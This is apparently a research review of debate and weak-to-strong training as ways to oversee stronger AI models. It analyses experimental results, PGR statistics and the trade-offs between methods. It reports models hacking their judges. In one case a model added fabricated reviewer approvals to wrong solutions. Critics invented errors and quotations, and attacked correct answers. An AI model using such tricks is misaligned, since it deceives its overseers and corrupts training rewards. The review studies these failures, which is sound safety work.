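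With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But when teacher and student were close in size, it often made little difference or did slight harm. Qwen-14B is only twice the size of Qwen-7B, so the confidence loss was unlikely to help much. In the tests by Lang and colleagues, the student trained with it scored 0.1 points below the ordinarily trained student on SciQ, 0.3 below on CosmosQA and 0.2 above on BoolQ. A variant that multiplies the teacher's and student's probabilities did about as well. These methods were therefore hardly more difficult to beat than ordinary training.

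### How much of the gain comes from debate

The debate student differed from the ordinary student in having teachers that read debates, but also in having four of them. Lang and colleagues ran versions in between, as well as two alternatives to debate. These are the accuracies of the resulting students:

| What the teachers had | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher, no debates | 91.5% | 88.0% | 88.2% | 49.5% |
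| One teacher, with debates | 91.7% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 49.5% |
| Four teachers, sharing the same debates | 91.8% | 88.3% | 88.4% | 49.7% |
| Four teachers, each with different debates | 92.6% | 88.7% | 88.8% | 50.2% |
| Consultancy | 91.5% | 87.8% | 88.3% | 49.3% |
| Market-making | 91.6% | 87.6% | 88.2% | 49.5% |

Letting a single teacher read debates adds at most 0.2 points, which on SciQ raises PGR from 44.1% to 50.0%. Using three more teachers that read the same debates adds another 0.1 points, and giving each teacher different debates adds a further 0.8, almost three quarters of the 1.1-point total gain. The pattern is similar on BoolQ and CosmosQA.

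This could mean that debate is valuable but a small model needs several samples of it, since one debate might miss the decisive fact and four are less likely to. The benefit could also come from averaging varied teachers, in which case any varied text from a stronger model would work. Testing an ensemble of teachers without debates, or four teachers that each read different background notes, would have helped to separate these explanations, but Lang and colleagues report neither test.

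The consultancy result might partly fill this gap. The other alternative, market-making, also has a single copy of Qwen-14B arguing, but always against whichever answer the plain teacher preferred. Students trained in these ways did no better than the ordinary student. If the comparison used four teachers with four different texts, as the debate condition did, then varied text is not enough to produce the gain, and much of it is due to debate. If it used only one teacher, consultancy should be compared with a single teacher that reads debates. In that comparison, debate leads consultancy by 0.1 to 0.4 points on the first three datasets.

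Lang and colleagues write that they train four teachers unless they state otherwise, and they describe the comparison as replacing debate within their approach, so it is more likely that they used four teachers here. They don't confirm this, or say whether each teacher had its own text.

Even on that reading, the alternatives were easy to beat. The consultant and the market-maker each gave one speech, while a debate had three. The consultant defended the wrong answer half the time, which Lang and colleagues acknowledge makes it a weak baseline. On SciQ, the market-maker must have argued for the wrong answer even more often, on roughly nine items in ten, because the plain teacher was right about 90% of the time.

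The researchers varied the number of debate turns and teachers on only two datasets, SciQ and AnthropicHH. Accuracy fell after three turns, as the debaters lost track of the long transcripts and their instructions. A fourth teacher clearly helped, but a fifth and sixth added little. If the researchers chose three turns and four teachers after seeing these test results, the headline numbers would be slightly inflated.

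### How small gaps inflate PGR

The PGR figures look much more impressive than the accuracies because PGR divides by the gap between the teacher and the ceiling, which is small. On SciQ that gap is 3.4 points, so an accuracy gain of 1.1 points adds 32 points of PGR. With a 10-point gap, the same gain would have added 11.

Sampling error grows in the same way. Lang and colleagues give no error bars and report no repeated runs. If their SciQ test set had 2,000 items, like Sang and colleagues' set, a score of 92.6% would have a margin of error of just over one point either way, or about 34 points of PGR. The gain over the ordinary student would be 22 items. Comparing two students on the same items is more precise than this suggests, and accuracy rose on every dataset, which counts in the method's favour. But retraining a model with another random seed can also change its accuracy slightly, and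 without repeated runs nobody can tell how much of a one-point gain comes from the seed.

AnthropicHH shouldn't count as a success. It is a choice between two labels, so guessing should score about 50%. The teacher scored 48.8%, the debate student 50.2% and the ceiling model, which was trained on correct labels, 50.8%. Even the ceiling model had learned almost nothing about which replies people prefer, so there was hardly any ability for debate to bring out. The 70% PGR is the student's 1.4-point gain over the teacher divided by the 2-point gap between teacher and ceiling. With 10,000 test items, the margin of error would be about one point either way, which is half that gap.

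Another problem with the PGR on the other three datasets is that its floor is the accuracy of the teacher that never read a debate. If reading debates had raised the four teachers' combined accuracy on SciQ from 90.0% to 92.6%, the student's PGR would still be 76.5%, even though it would be no more accurate than the teachers it learned from. The published tables don't include the accuracy of the teachers that read debates, so they don't show how much of the gain came from better labels and how much from the student becoming more accurate than its teachers. A developer who only wants an accurate student may not care, but Leike's proposal depends on the strong model improving on its supervisors even after debate has helped them.

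### Ensembles without debate

Other researchers have raised students' accuracy without debate, by combining several teachers. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained up to five copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model one after another, each concentrating on the parts of answers that earlier copies had got wrong. The copies then labelled questions together, and those with fewer errors had more influence. The student, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on these labels and on the questions and correct answers that the teachers had learned from.

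They tested this in two ways. In the first, the student and its teachers trained on random halves of a dataset. In the second, the teachers learned from easy questions and labelled hard ones, and the test questions were hard too. The figures are the student's accuracy with a single teacher and then with the ensemble:

| Dataset | Same difficulty | Ceiling | Hard questions | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
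| ARC (school science) | 56.7% → 58.7% | 59.4% | 45.4% → 46.7% | 51.2% |
| Quartz (cause and effect) | 85.0% → 88.1% | 88.8% | 83.3% → 85.7% | 87.5% |
| Math-mc (mathematics) | 62.9% → 65.0% | 65.9% | 55.9% → 59.7% | 60.9% |

At the same difficulty, the ensemble added two to three points, more than debate and four teachers together added in the experiment by Lang and colleagues. With the single teacher as the floor, PGR rises from 51% to 87% on ARC and from 49% to 91% on Quartz. A jump in PGR like the one on SciQ can therefore happen without debate, but these results don't show that ensembles beat debate, because the datasets and models differ.

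The ensemble also helped on hard questions, but its students were further below the ceiling there, especially on ARC. A student trained only on the correctly answered easy questions scored 45.4% on the hard ARC questions. Labels from a single teacher added nothing to this, while the ensemble's labels added 1.3 points.

The usual argument for ensembles is that teachers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) combines several weak models for this reason. Separately from their debate experiment, Sang and colleagues also trained an ensemble of seven copies of GPT-2 medium, an older language model, each on a different sample of the data. The ensemble was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 69.4% for a single model. Students trained on the ensemble's labels gained about one point.

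Another of their ensembles combined predictions from different layers of one model. It was slightly more accurate, at 71.9%, but both of its students did slightly worse than those taught by the seven copies. These differences are too small to trust on their own, but there is a theoretical reason to expect such cases. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study a simplified student that can only learn patterns of certain kinds. They split the teacher's error into a part that fits those patterns, which the student copies, and a part that does not, which it filters out. In the simplest case, with error measured as an average square:

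- teacher's error = copied part + filtered part
- student's error = copied part + the error the student would make even with correct labels

The student therefore beats its teacher only if the filtered part is larger than the error the student would make anyway. The teacher's accuracy does not determine whether this happens. In one example, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

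The same goes for choosing or weighting several teachers. An inaccurate teacher can still be valuable if the student filters out most of its errors, and adding an accurate teacher can be useless if the student would copy its errors. Li and Cai prove that in general no number of unlabelled questions is enough to find the best weights, though a modest number of correct labels can be. Their proofs cover students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, such as a simple classifier on top of a frozen model, but not fine-tuning a whole language model, which the debate experiments did.

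If something similar holds for fine-tuned models, the important question is which errors debate removes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives some encouragement. In the pairs where debate helped, the share of incorrect answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected correct answers about as often as before. Accepting well-defended wrong answers is probably the kind of systematic error a student would learn to copy. But debate may also introduce new systematic errors. The debaters in both student experiments were copies of the model that later became the student. If the copies share a misconception, four debates may well lead all four teachers to the same wrong answer, which the student already tends to give.

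### Larger gaps, harder questions and later work

Lang and colleagues did not test easy-to-hard generalisation. They split each dataset at random, so the teachers trained on debates about questions like those they would label, and the test questions came from the same datasets. To test it, they could have trained the teachers on debates about easy questions, as Agrawal and colleagues did without debates, and then had them label hard ones. The teachers would have had to follow arguments they could not have produced themselves, from debaters who might be wrong more often.

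The difference in capability was also small. The student had twice as many parameters as its teacher, whereas Leike had in mind models with up to 10,000 times the pretraining compute of human-level ones. He roughly guessed that simple weak-to-strong training might cover a factor of 10, and that another factor of 10 to 100 might come from judging work being easier than producing it. That would leave a factor of 10 to 100 for debate and other methods. Lang and colleagues suggested repeating the experiment with larger models, such as one with 72 billion parameters, but nobody appears to have published a replication.

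The nearest successor is *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025). Two models that could process images debated questions about pictures before a weaker judge that could only read text. Each debater defended only an answer it believed, so they debated only when they disagreed. The judge's verdicts were more accurate than either debater's own answers, and fine-tuning image models on verdicts from weaker judges improved those models' reasoning. This comes closer to training a strong model on debate outcomes, since the judge didn't first have to learn the task from correct answers. But the judge was weaker partly because it could not see the picture, so the experiment has the same limitation as the QuALITY debates in which the judge could not read the story.

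Other recent work improves the labels without debate. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small set of correct answers to train a network that predicts, from a teacher's internal activity, whether each of the teacher's labels is reliable. The student trains only on the labels predicted to be reliable, and can then teach a still larger model. Lang and colleagues' later method, selective weak-to-strong generalisation, doesn't use debate either. In 2023, Burns and colleagues tried a cruder filter that kept only the labels the teacher was most confident about. It helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but not when 70% to 80% were. The teachers on SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA were well above that level before they read any debates.

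## Rewarding a model for winning debates before a weaker judge

In most experiments so far, researchers first trained the judge or the teacher, usually on correct answers. The original proposal leaves the judge as it is and relies on the critic to make up for the judge's weakness. As the proposer becomes more capable, its errors get harder for the judge to spot, but the critic also becomes more capable, especially if one model plays both roles. If the critic keeps exposing errors that the judge would have missed, the verdict remains a usable reward even after the proposer becomes more capable than the judge.

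Developers can also train a model on an AI judge's verdicts without an opponent, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). It works for tasks that no program can grade, but the model tends to find answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind suspect that a model trained hard enough will learn to exploit any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something prevents it. They still expect developers to rely on AI judges, because people can't keep up with agents whose work on a single task may run to millions of tokens. In their plan, today's models judge the next generation, while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results.

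After training, they would keep only the proposer's first answer from the debate, so they would accept a critic that lies as long as the proposer's answers end up correct. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty.

### What the proofs leave out

The formal argument for debate assumes that the debaters already know how the judge decides. Under that assumption, a proposer does best by giving the true answer and supporting it with arguments that no reply can defeat. A model in training has to learn what the judge accepts from one verdict at a time, and Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that the proofs do little to establish whether it will succeed. They construct cases in which two opposed debaters cannot learn the right answers, although two cooperating debaters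 would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

Lechner and colleagues also show that a few wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes. In ordinary learning from labels, if k labels are wrong, a good learner makes about k mistakes, plus a number that becomes negligible as k grows. For debate, they describe problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes when the judge is perfect. With k wrong verdicts, every learner makes at least a constant multiple of d × k mistakes on these problems. If d is 10, each wrong verdict may lead to something like ten wrong answers. These are worst cases, and real training may produce fewer mistakes, but they undermine the assumption that a judge who is right 95% of the time will produce a model that is right as often.

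Small models may not learn from debate at all. Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on a variant in which one side splits a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true. A stronger model checked the final claims. The estimates did not reliably improve, and the first side's behaviour hardly changed during training. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what reinforcement learning can learn. But the smaller claims often had little to do with the original one, so the models may have been too weak for the task.

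### Training Gemini against a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues used much stronger models. The debater was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not yet through this kind of reinforcement learning. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students.

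Each debate went as follows:

1. The proposer reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem and both texts and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The proposer's reward r is the share of the eight votes in its favour. The critic's reward is 1 − r.

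One model played both proposer and critic, under different instructions, and was trained on the rewards from both roles. To train a turn, the researchers kept the earlier part of the debate fixed, had the model write several versions of that turn, and continued the debate from each version to a verdict. About half of each batch trained the proposer and half the critic.

The critic had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and lost reward in proportion to any excess. The limit did not apply to its private reasoning.

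For comparison, the researchers trained the same model by RLAIF, with the same judge but no critic. They also trained it by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. RLVR serves as an estimate of the ceiling. The best accuracies on held-out problems were:

| Training | Best accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval | Runs |
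|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 72.6% | 71.7% | 3 |
| Debate | 74.7% | 73.7% | 4 |
| RLVR | 77.3% | 75.9% | 1 |

From these figures Kenton and colleagues calculate the share of the gap that debate recovers:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 0.45

The 45% measures only what the critic adds, because its floor is the RLAIF model rather than a weak teacher. Measured from the judge's own accuracy of 66.7%, RLAIF without a critic already recovers about 56% of the gap, so the 45% isn't comparable with the PGR figures from the weak-to-strong experiments.

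The share is also imprecise. It would be about 23% if debate's true accuracy were at the lower end of its interval and the other two figures were exact. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate beats RLAIF at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent.

A developer without the correct answers couldn't measure accuracy, and so couldn't tell when to stop training to reproduce these peaks. Kenton and colleagues therefore care more about what happened afterwards. Accuracy under RLAIF peaked early and then fell while the reward kept rising. It levelled off under debate and stayed near its peak for many more steps, so a developer who trained for too long would have lost much less accuracy than with RLAIF.

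Debate reached its peak more slowly. The researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. When they matched proposers with critics from slightly earlier or later in training, the proposer seemed to improve for the first 40% of the run and the critic only for the first 25%. They don't know why the proposer didn't reach the RLVR ceiling.

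### How the unopposed model fooled the judge

The reward can rise because the solutions are better or because the judge has become easier to fool. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right solutions that it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 70 of these and 10 of the wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.58. If the model then gets no better at mathematics but learns to get 74 right solutions and 20 wrong ones accepted, its average reward rises from 0.80 to 0.94, while the judge's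 MCC falls to 0.34.

MCC fell steadily under RLAIF and stayed stable for much longer under debate. The transcripts give some idea of what went wrong without a critic. The model learned to add comments to its solutions in the voice of the judge, or of a critic who had found no mistakes. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly just repeated the solution.

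In one published example, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile during the day, one at a time and in numerical order, and the secretary always types the top letter. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The model assumed that letter 9 would always come first in the afternoon, and answered 128. The right answer is 704, because letter 9 might already have been typed in the morning or might arrive later in the afternoon. After its solution, the model added several imaginary reviews that found the logic sound. The judge repeated the faulty assumption and accepted the answer.

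With debate, the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the habit of impersonation. Some critiques identified real errors. In one run with a 100-word limit, the proposer found the minimum of an expression by setting a certain sum to its supposed lowest value. The critic pointed out that no three positive numbers could produce that sum, and the judge rejected the answer.

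Kenton and colleagues also tried two ways of making RLAIF harder to exploit without a critic. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions, and the model learned to fool it even faster. In the other, the model had to write its solutions in short numbered steps, which lowered its peak accuracy and did not stop accuracy from declining later. These results make it less likely that any change to the format would have worked as well as debate.

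### The critic can fool the judge too

Rewarding the critic for every rejected solution gives a second model an incentive to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without word limits, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The accuracy probably collapsed because a proposer that loses whatever it writes gets no signal about which answers were better.

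Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, whereas the proposer has to prepare for any objection. In their experiment, word limits were enough to restore the balance, and limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar results. But a short critique may be too short to explain a subtle error, and such errors are probably more common on harder problems. A limit that works for competition mathematics could therefore prevent a critic from explaining an error in a research proof.

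Even with the limits, the critic was not very honest. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but also complained about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real. These complaints occasionally won a vote but seldom a majority. The critic also used bold type and capitals to insist that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. The researchers tried two sets of instructions, one of which told the critic to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge. Both led to the same behaviour, because the critic received a reward only for rejections.

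The reward could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told the proposer to give convincing wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower but recovered to a similar peak, presumably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. With a weakened judge, they told the critic to mislead as well. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the verdicts got worse, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same. Kenton and colleagues admit that this is a mild test, because the models were following a prompt and had no aims of their own to protect. Two models that were already disposed to deceive the judge could cooperate in the debate, which would make the verdict unreliable.

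They also asked whether a critic could learn to be more useful if its reward depended on the truth. They froze the proposer and trained two critics on its solutions. They rewarded one for classifying each solution correctly, and it learned to do this reasonably well on held-out problems. They rewarded the other when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend right answers and attack wrong ones, and it improved only slowly.

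So the model could learn to recognise many wrong solutions, but had trouble convincing the judge that they were wrong. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or the judge may have changed them too rarely. If the same thing happens with stronger models, making the critic more capable will help less than the case for debate suggests, because the critic might find every error and still be unable to convince the judge.

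### A weaker judge and an extra reply

Flash Lite, the judge, is not much worse at these problems than the debater, which began slightly below the judge's 66.7% and ended about 8 points above it. To test a larger gap, the researchers prevented the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its explanation to fewer than 50 words. With these limits, it could probably solve few of the problems on its own.

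With no critic or only a single critique, the impaired judge's verdicts deteriorated faster than the unimpaired judge's had. They held up worst without a critic, better with a single critique, and best when the proposer could also reply. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With the reply, accuracy nearly matched that of the ordinary debate with the unimpaired judge. The judge's MCC was lower from the start but fell at about the same rate, so the proposer's final accuracy may depend more on the rate of decline than on how good the judge is at first.

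The extra reply made no difference with the unimpaired judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also found no benefit from rebuttals, though it involved no training. Rebuttals may be worth having only when the judge is otherwise easy to mislead.

The debates became worse. The critic invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it when the proposer couldn't reply. When the proposer could reply, it also used capitals and made accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. Accuracy still improved, which is encouraging. But the researchers weakened the judge by taking away its reasoning, which may not resemble judging a model that knows far more mathematics than the judge does.

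### Persuasion carries over more easily than mathematics

The held-out problems were a random half of the same dataset, so these results don't show whether training generalises to harder problems. A simple extension would train on the easier half and measure accuracy on the harder half, with the same frozen judge. Kenton and colleagues didn't do this, but they compared how well the rewards carried over to new problems of the same kind.

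Under RLVR, the model's reward was much higher on the training problems than on held-out ones. This gap was much smaller under an AI judge, with or without a critic. With only a fifth of the training data, the gap widened a lot under RLVR but only a little under RLAIF.

The gap between RLAIF and RLVR is not necessarily an advantage of AI judges, because RLVR rewards correct answers, while RLAIF rewards answers the judge accepts. A phrase that persuades the judge about one problem will probably persuade it about the next. For example, a model can add an imaginary reviewer's approval to the end of any solution. Mathematical methods are more specific, and a trick for counting typing orders doesn't help in geometry. Kenton and colleagues offer this as an intuitive explanation, and say they do not yet understand the gap fully.

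If they are right, judge hacking may generalise better than the skill developers want. A few training problems on which the judge is easy to fool could affect the model's behaviour everywhere, including on harder questions. A high reward on new problems would also be no evidence of accuracy on them. Under RLAIF with the smaller dataset, training reward rose faster, but accuracy on held-out problems was worse.

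### Wells and colleagues: better answers, worse verdicts

In an experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, the judge was less reassuring. The basic arrangement was the same, with a proposer solving a problem and a critic attacking the solution. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and the main judge was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The problems came from the two hardest of the five levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

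They tried a short version with one critique and a longer one in which the proposer replied and the critic then spoke again. They compared both with an unopposed proposer and with RLVR. With the Llama judge, the debate-trained proposers' accuracy on held-out problems was between that of the unopposed proposer and the RLVR model, as the researchers had hoped. With a copy of Qwen as the judge, the methods did not clearly differ. That judge's verdicts were almost perfect at the start, so a critic could do little to improve them.

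The Llama judge became much less reliable in the longer debates. After about 50 steps, it increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution harshly, calling it incomplete or inadequate without finding a specific mistake. The critic also learned to agree with the proposer in its first speech and declare the solution wrong in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly.

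The proposer kept improving while the judge rejected most of its correct answers, probably because of how the training uses rewards. The proposer makes eight attempts at each problem, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose half the attempts are right, and the judge accepts 20% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The average reward is then 0.125, with right answers averaging 0.075 above it and wrong answers 0.075 below. Training still favours right answers, even though the judge rejects 80% of them. If the critic ever persuades the judge to reject everything, this difference disappears and the proposer stops learning.

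So a judge can become less accurate and still provide a useful reward, as long as it still prefers right answers to wrong ones. But the developers would have to know that it does. On questions without known answers, they would see only that the critic was winning almost every debate, which could also mean that the proposer was almost always wrong.

The results come from a single random seed. Wells and colleagues also put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for the unopposed proposer, which may have exaggerated the difference. They published the results as a progress update, and no full paper appears to have followed. The held-out problems came from the same two levels of MATH as the training problems. Training on MATH's easier levels would have allowed an easy-to-hard test, but the researchers left those levels out so that the problems would not be too easy.

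### Why the two experiments differ

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes both experiments as progress and calls preventing the exploitation of judges an open challenge. The main differences between them are these:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reasons before deciding | Llama 3.1 8B, or a copy of the debater |
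| Problems | Hard for the debater at the start | Largely solved by the debater when it can reason at length |
| Critic's speeches | One, up to 150 words | One or two, each up to several hundred words |
| Accuracy without a critic | Rises, then falls | Rises |
| Accuracy with a critic | Rises, then stays level | Rises |
| Judge's verdicts with a critic | Stay accurate for much longer | Increasingly reject correct answers |

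Critique length is probably an important cause. When Kenton and colleagues removed their length limits but kept the same models and problems, the critic overwhelmed the judge, so the limits alone made the difference between success and failure in their experiments. The order of the speeches may also matter. The critic spoke last in the longer debates of Wells and colleagues, whereas Kenton and colleagues let the proposer speak last whenever they added a reply.

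A weak judge makes the problem worse. Llama was easier to sway than the Qwen judge, and when Kenton and colleagues impaired their own judge, it too was fooled by invented errors. But weakness can't be the only cause, because a judge as capable as the debaters still became somewhat less reliable.

Kenton and colleagues themselves emphasise the difficulty of the problems. Their debater had room to improve at both solving problems and criticising solutions. Qwen could already solve most of MATH, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments) at a time. If a proposer is nearly always right, an honest critic has few real errors to report, and almost all the reward it can still gain comes from attacking correct solutions. On that view, harder problems might keep the critic more honest, at least while it can still find the errors. Nobody has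 tested this by varying only the difficulty.

The two groups also emphasise different outcomes, but in both experiments debate with a weaker judge produced more accurate proposers than training without a critic. Wells and colleagues found that the proposer did not collapse without a critic, so debate had no collapse to prevent. This may be because they trained for a shorter time, but the training lengths are hard to compare. Wells and colleagues based their cost estimate on a run of 100 steps, while Kenton and colleagues report the length of their runs only in percentages.

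### Selecting the best debates instead of training

Full training runs are expensive, and their results are hard to interpret because a poor one may come from the debate format or from the training algorithm's settings. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment instead used best-of-N selection, which samples many answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one the judge scores highest. If that answer is also more likely to be correct, the judge's scores would probably make a useful reward.

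The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6. A smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each debate by giving a probability that the solution was correct. There were 28 questions, consisting of programming tasks, visual puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Sonnet got each of them right on between 5% and 60% of its attempts. For each question, the procedure was:

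1. Sonnet writes 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In debates with a rebuttal, it also writes 20 replies to each critique.
2. The judge scores every combination.
3. A solution's score is its expected score after the most damaging of m critiques.
4. The solution with the highest score among n solutions becomes the answer.

Raising n puts more pressure on the proposer, and raising m puts more on the critic. The researchers didn't have to draw new samples each time, because they could calculate the chance of each choice. If the solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), the solution with rank k comes out on top of n random draws with probability

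(k / N)ⁿ − ((k − 1) / N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top-ranked solution has an 18% chance of selection instead of 2%.

Without a critic, stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles. On the programming tasks, it increased the judge's approval while accuracy fell, which is judge hacking without any training. Adding a critic reversed this, lowering approval and raising accuracy. The critic also helped on the Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming tasks and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

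On the programming tasks and puzzles, debate did better than a proposer given as much extra room for reasoning as a debate would have used, so the benefit did not come just from generating more text. On the Lean proofs, the extra reasoning worked better. The results were similar with 30 questions chosen more randomly, and on the programming tasks they barely changed when the judge could reason before deciding.

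Using the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made no clear difference. In a follow-up, averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, but picking the most damaging ones added almost nothing, except on the programming tasks with a rebuttal. The researchers don't conclude that training the critic is useless, because their estimates get noisier as m increases and the solutions may not have been under enough optimisation pressure for a better critic to matter.

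On some questions, a stronger critic clearly helped because it found an input on which the program failed. One program was meant to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network. A critique that found no counterexample left the judge 59% confident in the program. Another critique tested a network with a centre and two outer points, for which the program's answer was 6, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. The program was wrong, but the critique also made a mistake when it said the answer should be 4. The correct answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first outer point and an average of four more to reach the second. The judge reached the right verdict on the program without noticing the critique's mistake.

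Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential to train the critic together with the proposer, because in preliminary runs with an untrained critic, debate did no better than RLAIF and sometimes worse. The two findings are compatible if an untrained critic is good enough at first but the proposer gradually learns to get past it. Over a long training run, the proposer would be trained against the same critic thousands of times and could learn which errors it misses. Choosing among 50 solutions that an unchanged model has already written gives the proposer no such opportunity. The results of Arnesen and colleagues loosely fit this explanation, since training both debaters through self-play made a fixed judge more accurate, though the debaters were assigned the answers they defended.

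Best-of-N selection can't show whether accuracy gained on easier questions would carry over to harder ones. The model's weights never change, so what works on one question can't influence the next, and there are no held-out questions to test. Arcadia Alignment names this as a limitation and suspects that real training may favour tricks that fool the judge on every question. The imaginary reviewers in the DeepMind experiment were a trick of this kind. A format that does well in best-of-N tests could therefore still fail in training.

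## Training on hard questions that can be checked instead of easy ones

Developers would depend less on easy-to-hard generalisation if they could train on hard questions and still check the answers. Ansh Radhakrishnan, who had trained the Claude 2 judge, argued for this in a 2023 post written with help from Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger. He thinks a subject may be hard to check simply because few people have worked on it, so it would be a mistake to rank subjects by how well people cope with them and count the ones nobody can evaluate as the hardest.

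In his example, cryptography may be no easier than AI safety research, but people can grade cryptography work reliably because they have put far more labour into the field. A model trained on cryptography would have to transfer its skill to a new subject, but not to harder questions. An important similarity is that designs in both subjects have to withstand an adversary looking for a way around them.

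Radhakrishnan expects this kind of transfer to be easier than transfer to harder questions, and thinks it would probably be enough for most of the work of making the first transformative AI systems safe. He presents this as an intuition and says he doesn't know cryptography well. The plan requires hard, checkable subjects that resemble safety research closely enough, and the model must work the same way on those subjects as it does on safety research.

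### Whether such subjects exist

Competition mathematics and programming are hard and checkable, but they are not much like safety research. Machine-learning research is closer. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trained critics to assess ideas for machine-learning experiments, which researchers can check by running the experiments. In one test, a model was trained to propose ideas with the critic's assessment as its only reward, and nobody ran the experiments during training. Its ideas still improved, most clearly on a task about generating graphs. However, a fairly short experiment can score these ideas, which is not true of many safety proposals.

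Cryptography may be harder to check than the example suggests. Experts can quickly confirm that an attack works, but they have no similar way to confirm that no attack exists. They trust established protocols partly because years of attempts to break them have failed, and a protocol a model has just designed has no such record. Training could therefore reward successful attacks more reliably than it rewards secure designs.

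More labour might not make all of AI safety research checkable either. Much of the research is empirical, and in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks people have a decent record of evaluating similar work in biology, physics and computer science. But some of it is conceptual, and people evaluate conceptual arguments mainly by thinking about them, which Carlsmith considers a comparatively weak method. He hopes that automating the empirical work first would produce better ways of evaluating the conceptual work.

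Radhakrishnan accepts a similar limit. He expects transfer from cryptography to population ethics, which asks how to compare futures with different numbers of people, to be harder than transfer to more difficult questions. But he argues that making AI safe looks more like another field of computer science. That is plausible for testing a monitoring system, though less so for deciding which values an AI should have. Where experts don't agree on any answers, researchers couldn't measure whether the transfer had worked.

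### Trials with the answers withheld

Researchers can also use subjects with known answers to test a training method. They withhold the answers from the supervisor, use any method they like to make the model as accurate as possible, and only then compare its work with the answers. They call this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the supervisor and that of the experts who supplied the answers. When a weaker model stands in for the human supervisor, Radhakrishnan would let researchers train that weaker model, but no other model, on some correct answers from the same subject.

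The mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues was close to such a trial, because they used the correct answers only for measurement. A trial in cryptography would be more informative about safety research. It could also use the models the developer plans to deploy, so nobody would have to extrapolate from weaker ones.

Testing transfer to another subject would require a trial that extends beyond cryptography. To rehearse the whole plan, researchers could train a model on cryptography with the answers, then move to a second field and withhold the answers there. Comparing that model with one trained directly on the second field's answers would show how much accuracy was lost by changing subject.

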